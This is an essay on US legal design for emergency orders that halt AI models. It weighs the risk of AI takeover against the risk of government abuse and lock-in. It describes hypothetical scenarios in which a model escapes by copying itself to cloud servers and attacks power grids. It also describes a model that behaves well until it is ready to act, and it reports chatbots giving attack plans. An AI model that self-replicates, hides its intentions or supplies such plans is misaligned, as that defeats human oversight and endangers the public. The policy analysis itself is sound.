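Requiring officials to have certain qualifications may not help much either. The law requires the Director of National Intelligence, whose office now leads the White House's AI task force, to have "extensive national security expertise". In June Trump named Bill Pulte acting director, and a civil liberties campaigner called him "entirely unqualified" in Techdirt's *702 reform*.

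But the Court also left open whether Congress may protect members of a body that exercises no executive power from removal. The Oversight Board only analyses and advises, so clear wording in its statute might have protected its members. Congress may therefore be able to protect the people who report on a halting order, though not the person who signs it. It can also assign oversight to people the president can't remove. Federal judges serve for life, state attorneys general answer to their own voters, and only Congress can remove the head of its auditor, the Government Accountability Office.

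Other countries have more freedom to make regulators independent. In 2010 the European Union's highest court ruled that Germany's data protection authorities had to be completely independent, which meant that even state governments could not supervise them. A European drafter could reasonably ask for an AI regulator with the same status.

### Ackerman's rising majorities

The law professor Bruce Ackerman proposed a stricter kind of expiry date in "The Emergency Constitution" (2004), which he wrote with terrorist attacks in mind. The executive could act alone for a week, or for two if the legislature was not in session. After that, every extension would need a vote, and the required majority would rise:

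| Period | Majority needed | Senators needed if all 100 vote |
|---|---|---|
| First week or two | None | None |
| Next two or three months | More than 50% | 51 |
| Next two months | 60% | 60 |
| Next two months | 70% | 70 |
| Every two months after that | 80% | 80 |

In the last stage, 21 senators could end an emergency. Under the National Emergencies Act, 34 senators can keep one going.

Ackerman expected the rule to affect behavior from the start. A president who knew he would soon need opposition votes would use his powers more cautiously. A legislator could vote yes the first time to show toughness and vote no later without looking weak. Ackerman also proposed giving opposition parties most of the seats on the committees that oversee the emergency, with full access to documents, and compensating innocent people whom the police had detained.

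Tribe and Gudridge (2004), in *The Anti-Emergency Constitution*, thought the scheme was too broad and too brief. Much of the best work against terrorism, such as translating and comparing information, is dull and continuous and doesn't need a declared emergency. They also expected politicians to use the emergency label readily. If an attack on a shopping mall killed a dozen people, few politicians would want to tell the families that it was not an emergency. After several false alarms, the public might stop taking the declarations seriously.

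In *Self-Defeating Proposals*, Vermeule (2006) argued that Ackerman's account of the problem undermines his solution. If frightened politicians rush to pass repressive laws, they seem unlikely to adopt a rule that restrains them. A legislature could adopt one in a calm period, but a simple majority could repeal it in the next panic if it were an ordinary statute. Tribe and Gudridge also doubt that the Constitution allows a statute to set the voting rules Ackerman proposes for Congress.

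Ackerman assumed that terrorists could kill a great many people but could not replace the government, so the country could survive letting an emergency lapse too early. Because an AI takeover would replace the government, letting 21 senators end a justified halt would be a serious risk unless ordinary law offered another way to continue it.

### The case for quicker authority

Karen Kornbluh, a former American ambassador to the OECD, thinks the greater danger is that democracies will act too slowly. *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, 30 November 2026) cites a test in which federal investigators pretended to be planning attacks. Within 12 hours, each of four leading chatbots had given them usable plans for setting off a bomb and sabotaging the electricity grid. The test is evidence of misuse, but Kornbluh also quotes Paul Christiano, a member of OpenAI's board, on "a meaningful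 risk" of AI takeover within six to 12 months.

Kornbluh argues that Congress can no longer pass a vague law and trust an independent agency to fill in the details. She proposes that the statute set firm duties for companies and require developers to prove that a model meets safety standards before release. Technical and national security experts would set those standards by a deadline, which is six months in one senator's plan. If regulators missed a deadline, default rules would take effect automatically. Citizens and state attorneys general could sue to enforce the law.

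Her example of a default rule comes from hazardous waste law. In 1984 Congress banned the burial of untreated waste unless the Environmental Protection Agency set treatment standards by certain dates, and the agency met the last deadline in May 1990. Default rules work well when an agency is slow, but they are less useful when it is hostile, because it can publish weak rules on time.

Most of Kornbluh's plan gains speed by leaving officials less to decide, which would also leave a would-be autocrat less to capture. For example, the duty to maintain a working off switch, which she takes from a House bill, applies equally to friendly and hostile companies. Her proposal for a new agency with its own funding is weaker. Her model for that funding, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, draws its money from the Federal Reserve, but in February 2025 its acting director declined to request the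 next instalment.

Some scholars would go further and rely on emergency powers. Schmidt and Kimbrell, in *Unlawful Actions for Good*, criticise a paper by Elena Chachko and Katerina Linos for defending presidents who use these powers for good ends. Chachko and Linos accept that emergency powers deserve their bad reputation. In an AI crisis, a president with no lawful way to act quickly would probably stretch an old law, as the Commerce Secretary did in June. That is a strong reason to pass a law in advance that lets the president act quickly within set limits.

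### A halting order in plain words

The draft below is for the United States. It takes its level of harm from the FRONTIER Act and assumes that a permanent AI safety law also exists.

1. Trigger: The under secretary may order people to stop training, releasing or running a named model if it has acted outside its developer's control and, unless stopped, will probably kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A company's opinions, contracts and politics are never grounds. No official may use another law to halt a model for loss of control.
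2. Evidence: The under secretary signs a sworn statement of the evidence, including anything that points the other way. The company gets a copy within 12 hours, and a lawyer with security clearance sees any secret part for it. Staff of the company or the government may give evidence directly to the judge, and nobody may punish them for it.
3. First duration: The order lasts 72 hours. Researchers may keep testing the model in isolation. A second order against the same developer within 180 days needs a judge's approval first.
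4. Court review: Within the 72 hours, a federal judge chosen at random hears both sides, with help from a technical expert whom the judge appoints. If the government shows that the trigger has probably occurred, the judge may extend the order to day 21.
5. Renewal votes: The order then ends unless Congress passes, and the president signs, a 60-day extension. The first extension needs a simple majority in each house, without a filibuster, and the second needs 60%. There is no third.
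6. Publication: The under secretary publishes the model's name, the grounds and the end date within 24 hours. The evidence follows by day 14, apart from details that the judge agrees to withhold. If it does not appear, the order ends. Any deal to lift an order goes on the public record.
7. Limits on data use: Officials may collect only what they need to enforce the order and find copies of the model. Reading a user's conversations takes an individual warrant. No other agency may use the data, and officials delete it within 90 days of the order's end.
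8. Compensation: If the judge finds that the evidence was inadequate, the Treasury pays the direct losses of the company and its customers.
9. Expiry: Every order ends on its date, even during an appeal. The power itself ends after three years unless Congress passes it again, and existing orders end with it. Any longer halt takes an ordinary injunction, after a trial, under the permanent law.

An emergency order can last at most 141 days, including extensions. It expires unless Congress passes an ordinary law to extend it. This avoids the problem in *INS v. Chadha*, where the Supreme Court struck down a law that let one house of Congress cancel an executive decision by itself.

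The Treasury has to pay the compensation. Kornbluh puts the budget of the government's AI testing centre at about $10 million a year. In the earlier example, a three-day halt cost $400 million. If the centre had to pay that for one mistaken order, it would use up 40 years of its budget, and no official would dare to sign a halt order.

### A real loss of control

Suppose a model copies itself on a Monday morning from its developer's servers to machines at 12 cloud companies, two of them abroad, and starts breaking into electricity networks. The developer reports it at noon, and the under secretary signs an order at three. Because the order names a model rather than a company, it binds the ten American cloud companies as well as the developer. On Thursday the judge sees the logs and extends the order. Congress extends it again on day 21 by a wide margin, and government lawyers use the time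 to prepare for a trial.

The order doesn't bind the two foreign companies or cover a copy on a machine that nobody has identified. Officials could search more widely if the draft let them examine every customer's programs, but the data limits exist to deny them that power. To keep those limits, the draft accepts some risk of missing a copy. A reader who thinks a single surviving copy could end human control will find this risk unacceptable.

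The speed of a halt would also depend on how soon people notice a problem. OpenAI's monitoring took nine days to raise an alarm about the break-in at Hugging Face, and no halting law could have recovered that time. A model that behaves well until it is ready to act would not meet the law's trigger at all. Permanent duties to test and report would help more with both problems than getting a halt order signed faster. Such duties are what Tribe and Gudridge meant by narrow, constant power.

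### A government that targets a critic

Suppose a president wants to silence a company whose chief executive has attacked him and whose model the opposition uses to run its campaign. Forty days before an election, the under secretary calls a minor test failure a loss of control and signs an order on a Friday evening. The company sees the evidence on Saturday. On Monday a judge finds that nothing suggests deaths or major damage, and the order ends. The company has lost three days, the Treasury compensates it, and a second order would need a judge's approval first.

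If the judge had been sympathetic to the president, the order could have lasted until day 21. A president whose party held the House and 53 Senate seats could then have won the first extension without opposition votes. That extension would have kept the model offline until well after the election, so the 60% vote would have come too late. Requiring 60% for every extension would prevent this, but would also let 41 senators end a justified halt after three weeks.

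The draft fails more completely if the president bypasses it. He could cancel the company's contracts, designate the company a supply chain risk or send it an export letter that cites foreign armies instead of loss of control. He could also threaten an order in private and let the company offer concessions, which the rule about publishing deals wouldn't cover because it applies only after someone has signed an order. The draft also gives the judge no way to enforce a ruling against a government willing to defy the courts.

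Officials who eventually lose in court may also keep what they gained for a long time before the ruling. The ABA Journal notes that before *Slaughter*, the Supreme Court had repeatedly let Trump dismiss agency members while their cases continued. A company that wins its case after two years may have no customers left by then.

### Spreading control more widely

One remedy is to require several bodies to approve each order. Suppose there are three, and each body has a 90% chance of approving a justified halt and a 20% chance of approving an abusive one.

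| Rule | Justified halts approved | Abusive halts approved |
|---|---|---|
| One body decides | 90% | 20% |
| Two of three must agree | 97% | 10% |
| All three must agree | 73% | 0.8% |

With these numbers, requiring two of the three bodies to agree allows less abuse and blocks fewer needed halts than relying on a single decision-maker. Requiring all three nearly eliminates abuse but blocks more than a quarter of needed halts. The figures assume that the bodies judge independently, which they won't if one president can dismiss the members of all three.

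*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) proposes dividing authority over AI among several levels and centres of government, following American federalism and separation of powers. It limits the proposal to liberal democracies because the system needs institutions that can already share power. State regulators would be the most useful part of such a system against a captured federal agency, because they could keep testing and suing when the agency stopped. They would be much less useful against an escaped model, which could move between states almost instantly.

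In *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (2023), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio proposes spreading control across countries by having an international network of laboratories research safe AI and defences against rogue systems. If several countries held the same defensive tools, a leader who seized one laboratory would not gain sole access to them. The network would still have to decide what to share, since each additional site gives spies another place to steal a model from. Its members would also need enough computing power to carry on if one country dropped out, which would be difficult if that country were the United States.

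## Weighing the risk of repression against the risk of takeover

Letting officials search every cloud customer's programs could help them find a copy of an escaped model that they would otherwise miss, but the searches could continue after the emergency ends. Every choice in a halting law involves a similar trade-off, so drafters need a way to decide how much extra risk of repression to accept for a given reduction in takeover risk.

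### A break-even rule

A measure is worth having if:

fall in takeover risk × loss from takeover > added lock-in risk × loss from lock-in + ordinary costs

Ordinary downsides include the burden of compliance, delayed medicines and any repression that later ends. Estimates of both risks have to cover the same period. The added lock-in risk is the risk of lock-in with the measure minus the risk without it, so it is negative if the measure makes lock-in less likely.

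Suppose a measure cuts the risk of takeover this century from 10% to 6% but adds one percentage point of lock-in risk. Because the cut in takeover risk is four times the added lock-in risk, the measure is worth taking, ordinary costs aside, unless lock-in is more than four times as bad as takeover. If the two outcomes are equally bad, it is worth taking as long as its ordinary costs are less than 3% of the loss from takeover.

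The answer depends heavily on the starting risk. The table assumes that the measure always removes 40% of the takeover risk and adds one point of lock-in risk.

| Takeover risk without the measure | With the measure | The measure passes unless lock-in is worse than takeover by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30% | 20 |
| 10% | 6% | 4 |
| 5% | 3% | 2 |
| 2.5% | 1.5% | 1 |
| 1% | 0.6% | 0.4 |

Someone who puts takeover risk at 1% should reject this measure unless they think lock-in is less than half as bad as takeover. They could still support a milder measure that removed a quarter as much takeover risk but added only 0.05 percentage points of lock-in risk, unless they think lock-in is more than twice as bad as takeover.

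The added risk of lock-in varies even more. For a bill that is certain to pass, the illustrative four-link chain gives an added risk of one percentage point. With the earlier figures for countries with strong and weak institutions, the same bill would add 0.02 points where institutions are strong and about 5 where they are weak. If it still cut takeover risk by four points, it would satisfy the rule in the strong group unless lock-in was at least 200 times as bad as takeover, but would fail in the weak group even if the two were equally bad. A law can cut takeover risk that much only where developers are training frontier models.

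Some people will refuse to trade freedom for a lower probability of takeover. They can set a ceiling on lock-in risk, reject every measure that exceeds it, and weigh the two risks only when choosing among the remaining measures.

### How far published estimates disagree

People in the AI industry call their best guess at the chance of catastrophe "p(doom)". Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) explains that some of them mean human extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety scientist, puts the chance at 99% or more. *Will AI kill us all* (Klainerman, 2026) lists two other high estimates. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, said about 50%, with no date, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

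Surveys give a better idea of the spread. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports answers that 1,321 AI researchers gave in 2023. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives experts' forecasts from May and June 2026 for two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant in 2030. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), 272 experts rated AI risks in anonymous rounds, and between rounds they could read one another's reasons and change their answers.

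| Source | Outcome | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, in Kauk | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | No date | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, slow progress | AI catastrophe that kills over 10% of people | By 2100 | 2% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, rapid progress | The same | By 2100 | 10% |
| Saeri and colleagues | Catastrophe from misaligned AI | By 2030 | About 17% |
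| Saeri and colleagues | Catastrophe from centralised power | By 2030 | 18% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, rapid progress | At least two more of the ten largest economies become authoritarian | By 2040 | About 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | Stable totalitarianism | About a century | 0.3% |
| Caplan | World totalitarian government that lasts a thousand years | Next thousand years | 5% |

These rows measure different things. Saeri and colleagues count an outcome as catastrophic if it causes, for example, more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, so an accident that severe would qualify even if people remained in charge. The Forecasting Research Institute counts deaths, which would leave out a bloodless takeover. Its figure for authoritarian countries includes regimes that voters or protesters might remove ten years later. Applying the rule requires an estimate of the lock-in risk that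 a safety measure would add, and none of these estimates isolates it.

The choice of average also matters. The rule multiplies probabilities by losses, so if every researcher's answer deserves equal weight, the right figure is the mean of 16.2% rather than the median of 5%. A measure that removed 40% of the risk would then cut it by about 6.5 percentage points instead of 2. But a minority of very high answers pulls the mean up (the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%), so a drafter who distrusts those answers will prefer a figure closer to the median.

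Kauk put the same question to 241 language models. Their median answer was 10%, and nine in ten answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. Surveys, experts or forecasters were mentioned in 18% of the models' explanations. Kauk concludes that the answers probably echo what people have written, so they are not a consensus of 241 independent opinions.

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to analyse arguments from a long-running podcast and found that disputes about existential risk come mainly from different forecasts and different beliefs about cause and effect. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, and Yampolskiy both regard extinction as unacceptable. LeCun expects countermeasures to appear, as they have with earlier technologies, and breakthroughs to spread too fast for anyone to keep a decisive lead. Yampolskiy compares permanent control of a superintelligence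 to a perpetual motion machine, and thinks humanity would get no second chance after a failure. New evidence could narrow a disagreement like this one, which is a reason for any law that depends on such estimates to require that they be reviewed.

Before they look at a risk estimate, officials can also state how much risk they would accept. IST's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* surveyed people who work in national security, and 61% thought the chance of an AI catastrophe had already reached the limit they would set for continuing to push for American leadership in AI. They answered before this year's incidents in which developers lost control of frontier models.

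### Could lock-in be as bad as extinction?

80,000 Hours thinks stable totalitarianism could be as bad as extinction or worse, because it would trap millions or billions of people with very little hope of recovery. A permanent tyranny could go on causing human suffering that extinction would end. Saeri and colleagues had trouble placing lock-in on a scale of harm. They put it at the same level as a million deaths, but acknowledge in a footnote that 100 million might be closer.

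On the other hand, people who live under dictators still fall in love, raise children and tell jokes, and most of them probably find their lives worth living. A regime that looks permanent may also fall, whereas extinction is irreversible.

If a free future has a value of 1 and extinction a value of 0, extinction loses 1. Lock-in as bad as extinction also has a value of 0, so life under it is, on the whole, no better than nothing. Lock-in four times as bad as extinction loses 4 and has a value of −3, so the misery would have to be three times as great as the good of a free future. Torture on a vast scale could make a regime that bad, but censorship, rigged elections and political prisoners would not.

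AI takeover only requires AI systems to gain lasting control, so it need not mean extinction either. In Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Tom Davidson leans towards thinking that a takeover by a person or small group would be worse. Developers train AI systems to be kind and honest, whereas evolution often rewarded people for selfishness. Someone who seized the world would probably be more ruthless than the average person, and might be vengeful or sadistic. He also expects an AI system capable of taking over to make fewer disastrous mistakes than a person would.

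Davidson gives several arguments against his own view. If an AI seized power, its training would have failed in at least one important way, and we know much less about the range of goals it might have than about the range of human goals. Even most bad people value friendship and pleasure, and a ruler with unlimited wealth has less reason to mistreat anyone. Future models will also learn mostly from automated tasks that reward getting results, so they might fill the future with things that people would find worthless. The break-in at Hugging Face somewhat supports this last worry.

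A commenter on *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* recalled that people on the forum LessWrong had previously concluded that a human takeover would probably be better. Neither side has much evidence, because nobody has seen the kind of AI system in question. A drafter might reasonably treat lock-in and AI takeover as about equally bad, then check whether the decision changes if lock-in is half or twice as bad. In the worked case it doesn't, unless the ordinary downsides are very large.

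The number of people affected matters too. About 4% of the world's population lives in the United States, so lock-in confined to that country would affect far fewer people than a worldwide takeover. But Forethought suggests that the best strategy for someone seeking to rule the world might be to stage a coup first in the country that leads in AI. Legislators in that country therefore can't assume that lock-in would be confined to it.

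### What each alternative hands to the state

Most people who argue about preventive measures favour one of six approaches, or a mixture of them:

| Approach | New power for the state | Main weakness against takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Open development | None | Nobody can recall a released model |
| Liability | Courts award damages after harm | Nobody could collect after a takeover |
| Resilience | Public spending and security standards | A capable enough AI system might get past the defences |
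| Audits | Access to developers' models and records | Finding a danger does not stop it |
| Licensing | A veto over models | A developer can hide or move abroad |
| Global halt | Control of training, large clusters and some research | A major state may refuse to join |

In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, made an early case that central control in the name of safety is dangerous. He was responding to a white paper that proposed safety standards and possibly licences for frontier models. He argued that nobody can make a general-purpose model incapable of harm, any more than they can make a harmless pen, so a regulator who insists on safety has to keep the public away from the model itself and let them use only a restricted service such as ChatGPT. If AI became very powerful, he argued, the few companies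 with full access would gain an enormous advantage. Others who wanted power would steal the models or try to join the licensing board, which could become "the most powerful group in the world". Howard warned that this might be impossible to undo.

He would rather regulate how people use AI. Whoever used a model to cause harm would be liable, and companies would have to disclose when they connected AI to sensitive infrastructure. He also supports open models, because they would let many more experts look for dangers and work on defences.

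Howard's argument about concentrated power has held up better than some of his other premises. He wrote that developing a model cannot be harmful because only using it can do harm, but the Hugging Face break-in happened during a developer's own tests. He also thought society had time, and cited an estimate, hard to rely on now, that put the chance of transformative artificial general intelligence by 2043 below 1%. His claim that gamers could pool their home computers to train a model supports Hanson's argument that controls on compute would have to keep spreading.

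Liability gives the state less discretion than any other rule that binds developers, but it deters too little when the possible harm exceeds what a company can pay. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion runs a 1% risk of causing $100 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $1 trillion, but the company can lose at most everything it has, so its expected loss is only $10 billion. Compulsory insurance would help with accidents, but no insurer could cover the damage from a takeover.

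Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, also fears central control, but he wants people to steer technology deliberately. In his 2023 essay "My techno-optimism" he proposed speeding up technologies that help defenders more than attackers, such as vaccines, cleaner indoor air and secure software. He reasoned that people who can easily defend themselves need a powerful protector less, citing Switzerland, whose mountains have made it hard to conquer.

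In a follow-up in January 2025, Buterin supported liability and described a stronger measure in case it wasn't enough. Governments could build a way to cut the world's available compute by 90% to 99% for a year or two. Industrial AI hardware would need signatures every week from three international bodies. Each set of signatures would cover all the machines at once, so an official couldn't use the system to shut down one newspaper. But any one of the three bodies could stop all the machines by refusing to sign.

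In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue that resilience is the most neglected defence and "must become central". Resilience means preparing society to withstand harm and recover from it, for instance by securing power grids. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they don't want safety to depend on keeping models out of the wrong hands or on making every model behave safely. They accept that slowing AI can gain valuable time, but they object that critics who rely mainly on a slowdown share many AI chief executives' belief that superintelligence would overcome every obstacle institutions put in its way.

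Narayanan and Kapoor set out an earlier version of this view in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, which compares AI to electricity and the internet instead of treating it as a separate species. In the November essay, they and Bommasani also cite their own tests, in which expert reviewers rejected research papers written by frontier AI agents. Resilience gives officials little they could abuse. It may be enough to prevent a takeover if slow-moving institutions and the difficulty of open-ended work continue to hold AI back, but it will not be enough if AI systems learn to plan around the people defending against them.

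Scher and colleagues, who support a global halt, write that avoiding extinction would take coordination among all the relevant companies and governments, because a race continues if anyone stays in it. They quote Yoshua Bengio's estimate of a 20% chance that AI turns out to be catastrophic and Dario Amodei's of 10% to 25%. Risks that high can justify accepting a much higher risk of lock-in. Supporters of licensing, such as Senator Schiff, want a veto on dangerous releases without stopping the whole field.

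An audit that checks whether an executive has made a model secretly loyal may also find goals that nobody intended, so Forethought lists audits among the measures that help against both coups and AI takeover. An audit that lowers both risks requires no trade-off between them. The experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues expected "pragmatic and cost-effective" measures in general to have a similar effect, lowering their estimate for misaligned AI from about 17% to 9% and their estimate for centralised power from 18% to 11%. But the survey didn't list the measures, and few of the experts are likely to have pictured a worldwide halt.

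A drafter should compare each measure with the next mildest one as well as with doing nothing. Suppose takeover risk starts at 10%:

| Measure | Takeover risk | Added lock-in risk | Net benefit if lock-in is 1.5 times as bad as takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audits | 8% | 0.1 points | 1.85 |
| Licensing | 7% | 0.5 points | 2.25 |
| Global halt | 4% | 3 points | 1.5 |

The net benefit is measured in hundredths of the loss from a takeover. With these invented figures, the halt is better than doing nothing but worse than licensing or audits. If lock-in is only as bad as takeover, the halt is best, with a net benefit of 3, compared with 2.5 for licensing and 1.9 for audits. So people who agree about every probability can still choose different measures if they disagree about how bad lock-in would be.

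### Whether doing little would be safer

In the podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (AXRP, 2025), Davidson says that by default AI development will concentrate control in the hands of very few people. He therefore doubts that we would get the world opponents of strong measures often use as a comparison, in which power stays widely spread. He ranks coups that use AI second in importance only to AI takeover, and thinks extra work on coups would do more good because fewer people are doing it.

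Companies have rarely overthrown governments, and Davidson couldn't think of a weapons manufacturer that had tried. An arms company depends on soldiers who are loyal to the state to use its weapons, and rival firms supply other weapons. AI could remove both obstacles if one or two developers supplied the systems that ran an army's autonomous weapons. This is speculative, and governments would have to buy those systems first. But it means there is some risk of lock-in even without a preventive measure. If doing nothing carries a 2% risk that a company entrenches itself, and a measure halves that risk but adds one percentage point of risk from officials, the total stays at 2%. *Extreme power concentration*, an essay on LessWrong, points out that solving the technical problem of control would not remove this danger.

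Howard partly agrees about companies. He points out that Google's data, chips and products reinforce one another, and that developers with the best models can use them to build better ones. His remedy is openness, but if governments do nothing, companies can still keep their best models to themselves. His essay is therefore a better argument against licensing than for leaving the industry alone.

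Governments might also do little now and overreact later. Howard cites research on "elite panic", the tendency of people in power to assume that the public will behave badly in a disaster and needs controlling. He also cites Naomi Klein's "shock doctrine", the use of public confusion after a shock to push through measures that favour corporations. He offers these as reasons not to regulate in a hurry, but they are equally good reasons to write laws before a catastrophe rather than just after one.

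That week may not be far away. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the median expert gave a 62% chance that AI will cause an event by 2050 that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. If such an event happens, the experts gave a 50% chance that it will come by 2035, so the overall chance by then is about 31%. They also gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. The Commerce Secretary's letter to Anthropic came two days after the survey closed, but it did not count as restricting a release because both models had already been released.

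Suppose a law that Congress rushed through after a disaster would add three percentage points to the risk of lock-in. With a 31% chance of disaster, waiting adds an expected 0.93 points. A careful law passed now might add 0.5 points. If it made the later law half as dangerous, the total would be 0.5 + 0.31 × 1.5, or about 0.97 points, slightly worse than waiting. If the early law also cut the chance of disaster to 20%, the total would fall to 0.8 points, and acting early would be safer even before counting the fall in takeover risk.

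The history of surveillance shows that an early law may not restrain a government in a later panic. In October 2001, President Bush secretly bypassed the 1978 law on national security wiretaps. But some experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey expected a smaller disaster to lead to protective rules before a larger one could happen. Drafting those rules in advance may help keep them narrow.
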